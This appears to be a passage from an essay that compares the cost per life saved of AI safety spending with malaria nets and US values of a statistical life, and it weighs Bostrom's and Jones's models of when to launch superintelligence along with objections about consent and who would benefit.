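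| Todd, first percentage point | $10 billion | 1 point | $130 |
| 2022 comparison, AI | $3 billion | 0.1 points | $375 |
| Todd, next percentage point | $100 billion or more | 1 point | $1,280 or more |
| 2026 calculator, 8 billion people and 0.75% risk | $720,000 over 3.6 years | 0.000004 points | $2,400 |
| Lewis | $100 billion over a century | 0.01 points | $132,000 |

All of these estimates multiply the reduction in risk by a similar death toll, 7.6 to 8 billion people, so they differ mainly in how much risk a dollar removes.

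The commenter and Lewis both assumed that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, but their estimates of the cost per life saved differ by a factor of about 1,000. The commenter assumed a 10% risk over 50 years and a single payment, while Lewis assumed a 1% risk over a century and a payment of $1 billion every year. The higher risk accounts for a factor of 10, and paying once instead of 100 times for a factor of 100. A price for "a 1% cut" is therefore unclear without the total risk it applies to and how long the payments last.

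A second commenter under the same post had started from labor instead. That model assumed that 10,000 researchers, each costing £50,000 a year, would cut the risk by one percentage point over ten years. The total is £5 billion, or about £2 per QALY. The commenter later thought the true cost should be 10 to 100 times higher, because each researcher probably costs more and the model's 7% risk was too high.

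More elaborate models have not narrowed the range much. One that a forum commenter cited in a discussion of GiveWell gives $16 to $12,000 per life saved in the present generation, which ranges from much cheaper than malaria nets to more expensive. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues) concludes that more money for AGI safety is justified even for the present generation, but that preparing for a collapse of industry is probably a better use of the next $40 million or so.

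### Which input matters most

The 2022 estimate for AI is the simplest to rerun with newer evidence. It has four inputs, counting as separate inputs the number of people alive now who will still be living at the time of a catastrophe and the share of them who would die.

The middle value for the chance of catastrophe is the LEAP experts' estimate of 5% by 2100. The low value, 0.12%, comes from a group of skeptics brought together by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the high value, 20%, comes from the institute's concerned group.

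The next input is the share of the risk that an extra $100 million a year for 30 years would remove. If philanthropic spending is about $500 million a year, the extra money is roughly a quarter of a doubling. Wiblin guessed that each doubling would remove 1% of the risk, so the extra money would remove about 0.3%. The high value is 3%, close to what a 10% cut per doubling would give, and the low value is 0.03%, which is Lewis's rate.

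The low, middle and high values for the share of people killed are 10% (where the LEAP question starts), 50% (Greenblatt's figure) and 100%. For timing, the values are the number of people alive today who would still be living in 60 years (2.4 billion), 30 years (5.7 billion) and 10 years (7.4 billion).

With all four middle values, the $3 billion saves

5% × 0.3% × 50% × 5.7 billion = 427,500 lives,

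at about $7,000 each. That is 19 times the original $375. The lower risk doubles the cost, the smaller effect of the money multiplies it by 3.3, counting survivors doubles it again, and deaths from other causes multiply it by 1.4.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low, middle, high | Cost per life at the low value | Cost per life at the high value |
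|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.12%, 5%, 20% | $292,000 | $1,750 |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.03%, 0.3%, 3% | $70,000 | $700 |
| Share of people killed | 10%, 50%, 100% | $35,000 | $3,500 |
| People now alive at the time | 2.4, 5.7, 7.4 billion | $16,700 | $5,400 |

The chance of catastrophe affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 167, while the effect of the money changes it by a factor of 100. This order depends on the ranges chosen. The low value of 0.12% comes from a group selected for its skepticism, and if it were 0.5%, the factor of 167 would fall to 40 and the effect of the money would matter most. The skeptics were also forecasting extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which would kill nearly everyone, so combining their figure with a 50% death toll overstates the cost. If everyone died, the cost per life saved at 0.12% would be $146,000.

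The other two inputs matter less. Moving both from their worst to their best values changes the result about 31-fold. Limited time for improving the estimate is better spent on what the money achieves, because thousands of people have already given their opinion on the probability.

At $7,000 per life saved, AI safety is less cost-effective than the average GiveWell grant. It is more cost-effective than a grant at GiveWell's funding threshold, if saving a life at that threshold costs $11,000. These differences are far too small to be meaningful, because two of the inputs can each change the estimate a hundredfold.

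### Errors to watch for

Several mistakes in this kind of calculation are large enough to reverse the result.

Confusing relative and absolute cuts in risk can badly distort the cost per life saved. In the 2022 comparison, reading "1%" as a full percentage point rather than 1% of the total risk would have given $37.50 a life instead of $375. The size of the error is one divided by the total risk, so it is largest for people who think the risk is low. The mistake makes a program look ten times too good with a 10% risk, and a hundred times too good with Lewis's 1% risk.

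Treating existential risk as extinction risk counts survivors as dead, because people can survive some existential catastrophes. MacAskill pointed out how easily people do this when he responded to someone who had written that 20 percentage points of existential risk leaves an 80% chance of survival.

In the $500 million example, the number of expected lives saved depends heavily on how many people an existential catastrophe would kill. The calculation puts extinctions at only 10% of existential catastrophes and treats the other 90% as killing nobody, which gives 320,000 lives saved. That is too low, but counting every existential catastrophe as the death of everyone would give 3.2 million, which is too high. If existential catastrophes from AI kill half of humanity on average, the answer is 1.6 million, five times the original figure.

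Multiplying the reduction in extinction risk by the world's population is most misleading for a program that prevents extinction without preventing the disaster. Suppose a $1 billion refuge would keep 10,000 people alive after everyone else had died, and that it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It saves ten people in expectation, at $100 million each, but multiplying by 8 billion would give 8 million lives at $125 each. A longtermist might still want the refuge, because those 10,000 people could rebuild, but a donor who counts only people alive now should not pay for it.

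Averaging several costs per life saved gives the wrong answer unless each is weighted by the number of lives saved. In an example from GiveWell, $1 million saves 200 lives at $5,000 each and another $2 million saves 250 at $8,000 each. The correct average is $3 million ÷ 450 lives, or about $6,700, while the simple average is $6,500.

The error is small there because the two costs are similar, but the possible costs for AI differ widely. Suppose a donor thinks the low, middle and high values for the share of risk removed are equally likely. The costs per life are then $70,000, $7,000 and $700, which average about $26,000. But the $3 billion would save 43,000, 428,000 or 4.3 million people, an average of 1.6 million, and dividing by that average gives $1,900 per life. The donor should use $1,900 because it is based on the number of people the money can be expected to save. Averaging the costs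 also fails if the program might save no one, because the cost per life in that case is infinite, which makes the average infinite too.

Averaging the lives saved is correct, but it makes the answer depend heavily on the most optimistic value. In this example, 90% of the expected lives come from the one-third chance that the money removes 3% of the risk. To match malaria nets at $4,100 a life, the $3 billion has to save about 732,000 people on average. An 8% chance of the high value is enough if the remaining probability goes to the middle value, but it takes about 16% if the remainder goes to the low value. With these inputs, whether AI safety work matches nets can therefore depend on whether a donor gives the high value a 10% or a 1% chance.

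## Counting years of life, including radical life extension

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill people of all ages, while malaria nets mostly save small children. Counting lives gives all these deaths equal weight. Someone who thinks a death is worse the more life it cuts short can count years of life instead, as health economists usually do.

Counting years of life rather than lives favors charities that save children. Suppose a net saves a child who then lives another 60 years. At $4,100 per life, each year of life costs about $68. The middle estimate for AI safety was $7,000 per life, for a catastrophe thirty years from now. The 5.7 billion people alive today who would still be living then would lose a total of about 154 billion years, or 27 each, so each year of life saved through AI safety costs about $260. Nets are 1.7 times as cost-effective as AI safety if we count lives,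 and 3.8 times if we count years.

The later the catastrophe, the wider the gap.

| What the money prevents | Cost per life | Years lost per death | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's death from malaria | $4,100 | 60 (assumed) | $68 |
| AI catastrophe in 10 years | $5,400 | 39 | $140 |
| AI catastrophe in 30 years | $7,000 | 27 | $260 |
| AI catastrophe in 60 years | $16,700 | 13 | $1,250 |

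Some people will object to counting years of life because it favors the young. If a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has nine, saving the younger person counts for nearly seven times as much. Anyone who thinks that is unfair has reason to count lives instead.

The table is also based on ordinary lifespans for people who escape the catastrophe. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and slow or reverse aging, everyone killed in the catastrophe would lose far more than 27 years, but so would everyone who died of old age before those treatments became available.

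### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts from that second loss. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease will do so before long. He thinks it is wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because not building it wouldn't keep people safe either.

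His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person would live 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Like Lewis's similar shortcut, this estimate is a few years too low, but that hardly affects the result.

Bostrom assumes that, with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult's. In rich countries, about 0.05–0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year. If the rate stayed at 0.07% at every age, average remaining life would be one divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years, and half of people would die within about 970 years. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections.

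If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk would fall to 33%. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, it would rise to 66.7% for the 60-year life and 98.6% for the 1,400-year life.

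In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom says that reading the result as a claim that a 97% risk is acceptable risks being highly misleading. The model shows only that, if its assumptions are true, life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level. It leaves out who gets the extra years, and it counts the thousandth year as much as the fiftieth. Bostrom also says that the paper as a whole does not by itself support any particular policy.

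A commenter found another reason for caution in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says the risk figure can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for certain death for 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think the first is worse, since it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. If so, life expectancy alone can't settle whether to launch.

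### How long to wait

Waiting is also an option, and safety research might lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. He sets these at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

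t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by r gives 0.67 years, or eight months. After that, another year of research would lower the risk by less than the chance of dying during that year.

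| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter noticed the misprint, and the formula confirms the higher figure.)

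The waits are longest when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly but steadily. If research lowers the risk quickly, there is soon little left to gain by waiting, and if research doesn't lower it at all, waiting is pointless.

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, an average of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The long life is therefore worth 1.8 times as much as the ordinary one, down from 35 times, and the highest tolerable risk in the launch-now-or-never model falls from 97% to about 44%.

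Next he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which makes people more impatient. Lastly, he allows extra years to be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. If the value of extra years diminishes at the rate he takes from health economics, and future years are not discounted, 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as 40.

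| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Also with life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Also with extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

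Even the most cautious of these people would accept considerable risk. In the last version, someone who starts with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year launches when it reaches 20.6%.

A more detailed model divides the wait into the years before AGI exists and any pause between having it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

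Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly toward AGI, then being ready to pause before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This advice assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen and that someone will be able and willing to pause at that point. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

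### Safety work that causes no delay

Preventing a catastrophe does more good if the people saved would live longer. Suppose a program saves an expected 8 million lives by lowering the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points, and does not slow AI down. If each person saved would live another 40 years, the program saves an expected 320 million years of life. If radical life extension raised that to 1,400 years each, the total would be 11.2 billion, or 35 times as many.

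Radical life extension does much less for AI safety in the comparison with malaria nets, because a child saved today might live to benefit from it too. Suppose successful AI arrives in thirty years, the child has a 97% chance of living that long, and there is a 95% chance that the AI does not kill everyone. The child can then expect about 1,300 years of life, so nets cost roughly $3 per year of life. AI safety work at $7,000 per life would cost $5 per year. Nets are still between one and a half and two times as cost-effective, as they were when we counted lives, because being five instead of 40 is a trivial advantage if everyone has more than a thousand years ahead of them.

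The result would change if the new medicine reached only the richest fifth of the world. The child saved by nets would probably still get 60 years, at $68 per year, while people saved from the AI catastrophe would get an average of about 300 years, at $23 per year. AI safety would then be about three times as cost-effective as nets, entirely because the rich would live so long. A donor who thinks that is a bad reason to let children die should count lives instead, or cap the number of years that count for any one person.

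### What a year's delay costs

The prospect of much longer lives counts against safety measures that slow AI down. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive. If successful AI would end those deaths, each year of delay deprives 62 million people of their chance at a much longer life. To make up for this, a year of delay has to lower the risk of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points.

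At that rate, the 0.1-point program would justify about seven weeks of delay. If it delayed AI by a year, people alive today would lose far more years of life than they gained.

When the risk from AI is high, a one-year delay has to reduce it by less to be worthwhile, because people who die during the delay would have benefited only if the AI had turned out safe. If the risk is 50%, the delay has to lower it by only about 0.38 percentage points.

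In years of life, the threshold is 0.75% multiplied by the average number of years that success would add, then divided by the average number that a catastrophe would take away. It also depends on how good the medicine is and how many people get it.

| What success brings | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets 1,400 years | 0.75 points |
| One person in ten gets 1,400 years, the rest 40 | 0.60 points |
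| Everyone gets 60 years instead of 40 | 0.25 points |
| One person in a hundred gets 1,400 years, the rest 40 | 0.20 points |

Limited access lowers the threshold less than one might expect, because a catastrophe would also take away those very long lives. The size of this effect also depends on whether one counts years or deaths. Someone who counts deaths and thinks the medicine would reach one person in ten would multiply 0.75 by a tenth and get 0.075 points.

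New treatments need clinical trials, and then factories and clinics to deliver them, so they might reach most people twenty years after the AI that made them possible. Even with this lag, if AI arrived a year later and everything else moved back with it, people would still miss one year of treatment, though at a later date. The loss would be smaller if some of the work could go ahead in the meantime, for example because weaker AI systems had already found the drugs. If a year's delay in superintelligence held the treatments up by only three months, the threshold would fall to about 0.19 points.

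Delay does much more harm in Bostrom's timing model than in this calculation because his model uses a constant death rate. For people to live an average of 40 more years, that rate has to be 2.5% a year, more than three times the real one. At that rate, 22% of today's population would die during a ten-year wait. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, and with realistic ages the figure is about 7.5%.

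Correcting this changes some of the answers a lot. In the simplest version, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about ten years. For a 50% risk, it rises from 9.4 years to about 16. At 5%, launching immediately is still best. The correction matters less if people discount at 3% and life after the launch is twice as good, because much of the harm of waiting then comes from postponing those better lives. In that case, the best wait for the 20% risk is about two years. Bostrom's general point, that people die during a delay and so it needs to make the launch safer, still holds. But his very short waits result partly from the simplified death rate.

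### Falling mortality in Jones's model

Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*, beginning with income. In his more detailed model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He asks how large that risk can be before society should reject AI.

The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with gamma. When gamma is close to 1, extra income still helps people who are already rich. At 2 or 3, its value falls so fast that even infinite income would raise well-being by only a limited amount.

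| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk, mortality unchanged | Highest acceptable risk, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk jumps because, as Jones put it in his 2025 talk, each person dies of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters.

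Most of the jump comes from the lower death rate, and the rest comes from the extra income. With a 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate, a person's remaining life is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. Someone should then accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything, because 75% of 67 is about 50.

Jones adds up the welfare of everyone in the model, including people born later, so the result is not strictly about the present generation. But the same numbers follow for people alive today if they discount their own future at 1% a year. The numbers also don't depend on anyone living for a thousand years, so they are more useful than Bostrom's 97% to someone who doubts that medicine will defeat aging.

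Halving everyone's death rate is still a very large assumption. Jones stresses that he wants to show which factors matter, not whether to shut AI down. He leaves out spending money on safety or waiting for the risk to fall. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that people who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

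Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model, along with ordinary growth of 2% a year when AI is not in use. This growth makes high risks less attractive, since people get richer even without AI. Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the pause did slightly more harm than good because it postponed faster growth. It helped when extra income stayed valuable as people got richer and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but later found an error in the code. After the correction, pausing is best in some cases where the original result was not to pause at all.

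### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a well-designed superintelligence could greatly extend life, but he finds Bostrom's argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, but a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström would not require unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

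Häggström also doubts that Bostrom is measuring what people want. Most people would think it mad to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and they would not answer even 1%, let alone 20% or 95%. Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that they are confused about their own interests, and he does not favor that kind of paternalism when everyone might die as a result.

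Bostrom did not answer Häggström directly, but he replied to a commenter who raised a similar point. He said one can work out what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain an operation to a patient who has the final say. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it is not permission to act on the result. Häggström mainly worries that the head of an AI company will take the calculation as encouragement, and Bostrom conceded that people might well misuse the paper in this way.

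Delaying superintelligence also raises a problem of consent. A terminally ill person might gladly accept a 20% risk for a chance at a cure, and a long pause would take away that chance without their consent. No policy on superintelligence will have everyone's agreement, which is a reason to decide through some public process rather than in a company's boardroom.

### Who gets the extra years

People would also disagree because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose success adds 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with nine years left would gain from the launch at any risk below 69%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, so a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would move faster.

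One objection is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so later years matter little. On this view, the young have the most to lose from a gamble. Bostrom thinks this intuition confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

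Bostrom's averages also assume that everyone gets the new medicine. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest tolerable risk would be about 1 in 80,000. Bostrom puts most questions about who would benefit outside the scope of the paper. That is reasonable for a simple model, but anyone who uses its results to argue for developing AI quickly has to explain why the medicine would reach most people.

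They also have to explain why radical life extension needs superintelligence. Another commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely it is that ordinary research, or weaker AI, will extend life first. He does calculate what would follow if it did. In a scenario where AGI is already available and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if mortality has fallen to the 1-in-1,400 level, and to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. In his reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile.

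### Fates worse than death

Bostrom's first model has only two outcomes, a very long life or a quick death. Several commenters pointed to a third, in which whoever controls the AI keeps everyone else in permanent servitude. Life extension could then prolong the victims' suffering to 1,400 years.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and one year of misery cancels out one good year. The condition becomes

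(1 − x − 0.1) × 1,400 − 0.1 × 1,400 > 40,

and the highest tolerable risk of death falls from 97% to 77%. If a year of misery cancels out ten good years, a 9% chance of this outcome makes launching worse than never launching, even with no risk of death at all.

One reply was that rulers would have no economic reason to keep servants if machines did everything better. The original commenter answered that powerful people often enjoy dominating others for its own sake. Neither had evidence about how likely such an outcome is. But given the arithmetic, anyone who thinks it at all likely can't use long lives as a simple argument for speed.

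### Children and the world going on

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that years of life don't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom answers that the effects within families roughly cancel. A grandmother might want a slower launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have plenty of time, but they might want a faster one for her sake.

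This is less convincing for people's wish for the world to go on. Dying parents usually take comfort in thinking their children will outlive them, and extinction would take that comfort away from everyone at once. Bostrom said this wish belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has left for possible future work. But living people have the wish now, so the present-generation case can include it without giving future people any weight of their own.

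The answer changes if people would sacrifice even a modest share of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. A commenter reran the simplest timing model on the assumption that they would give up 10%. With a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008.

How much people would give up is uncertain. Another commenter doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Someone else replied that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily until they died. Both could be right, since a person can be horrified by the end of humanity and still do little to prevent it.

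## Comparing with what governments pay to save a life

Comparing AI safety with malaria nets sets a very demanding standard, because few things save lives as cheaply. Governments accept much higher costs. The US Department of Transportation considers a safety measure worthwhile if it costs up to $14.2 million for each death it prevents, roughly 3,500 times what GiveWell expects to pay in the Congo.

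### Where the official value comes from

Economists infer the value of a statistical life mostly from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) emphasize in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that this value is not a price on any particular person.

Suppose two construction jobs need the same skills and hours, but accidents kill 4 in 100,000 workers a year in one and 14 in 100,000 in the other. The extra risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the more dangerous job pays $1,400 more a year, 10,000 workers together accept $14 million for one additional expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14 million.

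Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare thousands of workers and adjust for education, experience and industry. The adjustment is never perfect, because dangerous jobs are often also dirty or remote, and part of the extra pay is for that. Workers may also not know how dangerous their job is, and those who choose it may mind danger less than most people do.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they would pay for a given cut in risk. But people's answers often vary too little with the size of the cut. If they would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and only $900 to remove one twice as large, the VSL is $7 million by the first answer and $4.5 million by the second. Researchers do have many studies to compare. Hubbell and Krupnick cite a 2025 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covers 277 studies from 49 countries.

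The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) drew on such studies to set a value of $9.1 million for 2012. The department has since raised the value in line with prices and real incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, gives a current figure of $14.2 million, for 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or nearly $12 million today before any adjustment for higher incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services uses about $13 million.

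All three are well above the $4 million that Shulman gave in his 2021 interview. At $14.2 million each, the 6,500 American lives in the first section's $10 billion example would be worth $92 billion instead of $26 billion.

US agencies generally use one value for all ages, so the official test counts lives rather than years of life. The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult rate, but it returned to a single value in February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports.

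### What health services will pay

Health services usually use lower figures, stated per QALY. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should fund, long used a range of £20,000–30,000. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise it to £25,000–35,000 as part of a deal with the United States over drug prices. The US has no official threshold, and the law forbids Medicare, the public insurer for older people, to use one. American analysts commonly cite $50,000–150,000.

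For comparison, $14.2 million spread over 40 remaining years of life is $355,000 a year.

Much of the gap comes from asking different questions. In Britain, the Treasury asks what people would be willing to pay for a QALY and uses £70,000, in 2020–21 prices. NICE has to account for a fixed health budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care. In 2015 a team led by the economist Karl Claxton estimated that the health service was producing an extra QALY for about £13,000. A drug that costs £30,000 per QALY is therefore cheap by the Treasury's figure, but paying for it could still reduce patients' health overall.

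### What programs cost in practice

The best-known comparison of actual costs is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, which Tammy Tengs and colleagues published in 1995. They collected published cost estimates for 587 measures in the US and converted them to dollars per year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life, 1993 dollars | In 2025 dollars, roughly |
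|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 | $42,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 | $107,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2.8 million | $6.2 million |
| All 587 | $42,000 | $94,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The study included measures that nobody had adopted, and critics found that regulators had never put most of the extreme environmental examples into effect, yet people have often cited it as proof that governments waste money on environmental rules. It is best treated as historical evidence that costs varied enormously at a time when agencies already had official values for a life.

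A recent environmental rule has a very different cost per life saved. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limit on fine soot particles, which it expected to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. Hubbell and Krupnick quote the EPA's estimate of up to $46 billion in net benefits, with as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Subtracting that dollar leaves a net benefit of $76, which implies a total cost of about $600 million ($46 billion ÷ 76), or about $135,000 per death prevented if the rule prevents all 4,500.

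Road safety measures can cost even less per life saved. One informal estimate for networks of protected bike lanes is well under $100,000. But Congress decides how most federal transport money is spent, and much of it goes to expanding highways, which can add to road deaths. An official value of $14.2 million per life doesn't mean that the government looks for every measure that could save a life for less.

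Asteroid defense is the closest precedent for AI, because the US already pays to prevent an event that could kill everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, the economist Chevalier (2025) estimates what this protection costs. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier puts total US spending at a generous $3 billion and guesses that the program halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that cuts the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,100 of 340 million Americans in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each.

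That figure is probably too low. The yearly risk includes about a 1-in-a-million chance of a smaller asteroid landing in the US, which could destroy a city but would not kill the whole population. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilization, and assuming they would kill everyone, raises the cost to $1.2 million per American life. If everyone in the world counts, the same $3 billion saves 57,000 people at about $52,000 each.

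AI safety also has two places in the table, one counting lives worldwide and the other counting only American lives. The middle estimate two sections ago was $7,000 per life saved worldwide. Americans are about 4.1% of the world's population, so the cost per American life saved is about $170,000. It would be slightly more after adjusting for age, because Americans are older than average and a smaller share of them would still be alive in thirty years.

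| Program | Whose lives count | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets in the Congo | Mostly young children there | $4,100 |
| AI safety, middle estimate | Everyone alive today | $7,000 |
| Asteroid defense | Everyone | $52,000 |
| Protected bike lanes, informal estimate | Local road users | Well under $100,000 |
| 2024 soot limit | Americans | $135,000 or more |
| AI safety, middle estimate | Americans alive today | $170,000 |
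| British health service, 30 healthy years at £13,000 each | Patients in England | About $500,000 |
| Asteroid defense | Americans | $1.2 million |
| *Most the US Department of Transportation would pay* | *Americans* | *$14.2 million* |

On these numbers, AI safety costs the US government about as much per life saved as the soot limit and about a seventh as much as asteroid defense. But scientists can count dangerous asteroids and measure the effects of soot, while the AI figure depends on guesses about both the risk and how far spending would reduce it.

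The spending still passes the test if one estimate is pessimistic. With the skeptics' 0.12% chance of catastrophe and everything else at its middle value, the cost rises to about $7 million per American life, half the limit. The spending fails if it also removes only 0.03% of the risk, as Lewis's rate implies, because the cost is then $71 million per American life.

### Why $10 million and $5,000 are not rival prices

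A VSL of around $10 million is the most that people would pay to save a life, while the $5,000 or so that a good charity needs is what saving one costs. Similarly, someone dying of thirst might give everything they own for a bottle of water that sells for a dollar. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that one of them is badly wrong, as people sometimes conclude.

A government deciding whether to tax people for more safety should use the VSL to judge whether the safety is worth more to them than whatever else they would buy. A donor has already decided to give the money away, so the alternative to one life-saving program is another one. Road projects, AI safety and malaria nets can all pass the official test, so passing it doesn't help the donor choose between them. With $14.2 million, the donor could prevent one death through a road project that barely passes, about 2,000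 through AI safety at the middle estimate, or about 3,500 through malaria nets.

The break-even formula shows how far apart the tests are. For the government's version, the VSL replaces the charity's cost per life, and the national population replaces the world's:

required cut in probability = money spent ÷ (VSL × national population).

A $1 billion program is worth its cost to Americans if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by at least 1 in 4.8 million. If everyone in the world counts equally, the program has to lower that risk by about 1 in 33,000, nearly 150 times as much, to match malaria nets, which save a life for $4,100. A $1 billion program that lowers the risk by 1 in a million therefore clearly passes the government's test, conclusion (b) in the first section, and clearly fails the donor's, conclusion (c).

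The two figures also usually describe different people. The $14.2 million is what Americans would pay for their own safety, and poorer people would pay less because they have less money. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half the American ones, in line with incomes. If the VSL falls in proportion to income, a person with a hundredth of the average American's income has a VSL of $142,000. That figure doesn't measure what the person's life is worth, and a donor who assumes it does will always favor the rich. Even at $142,000, nets are worth 35 times what they cost.

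### Applying the VSL to everyone at once

Wage studies measure risks of about 1 in 10,000 to individual workers. An AI catastrophe might carry a risk hundreds of times as large, and it would strike everyone at once. Applying the value of a statistical life (VSL) to it means extrapolating from small risks to large ones and from one person to everybody, and the wage data alone don't support either step.

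The first step fails when the risk is large enough, because people can't pay more than they have. At a flat rate of $14.2 million per life, someone would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, but they would have to pay $7.1 million to remove a 50% risk, which is more than most people have.

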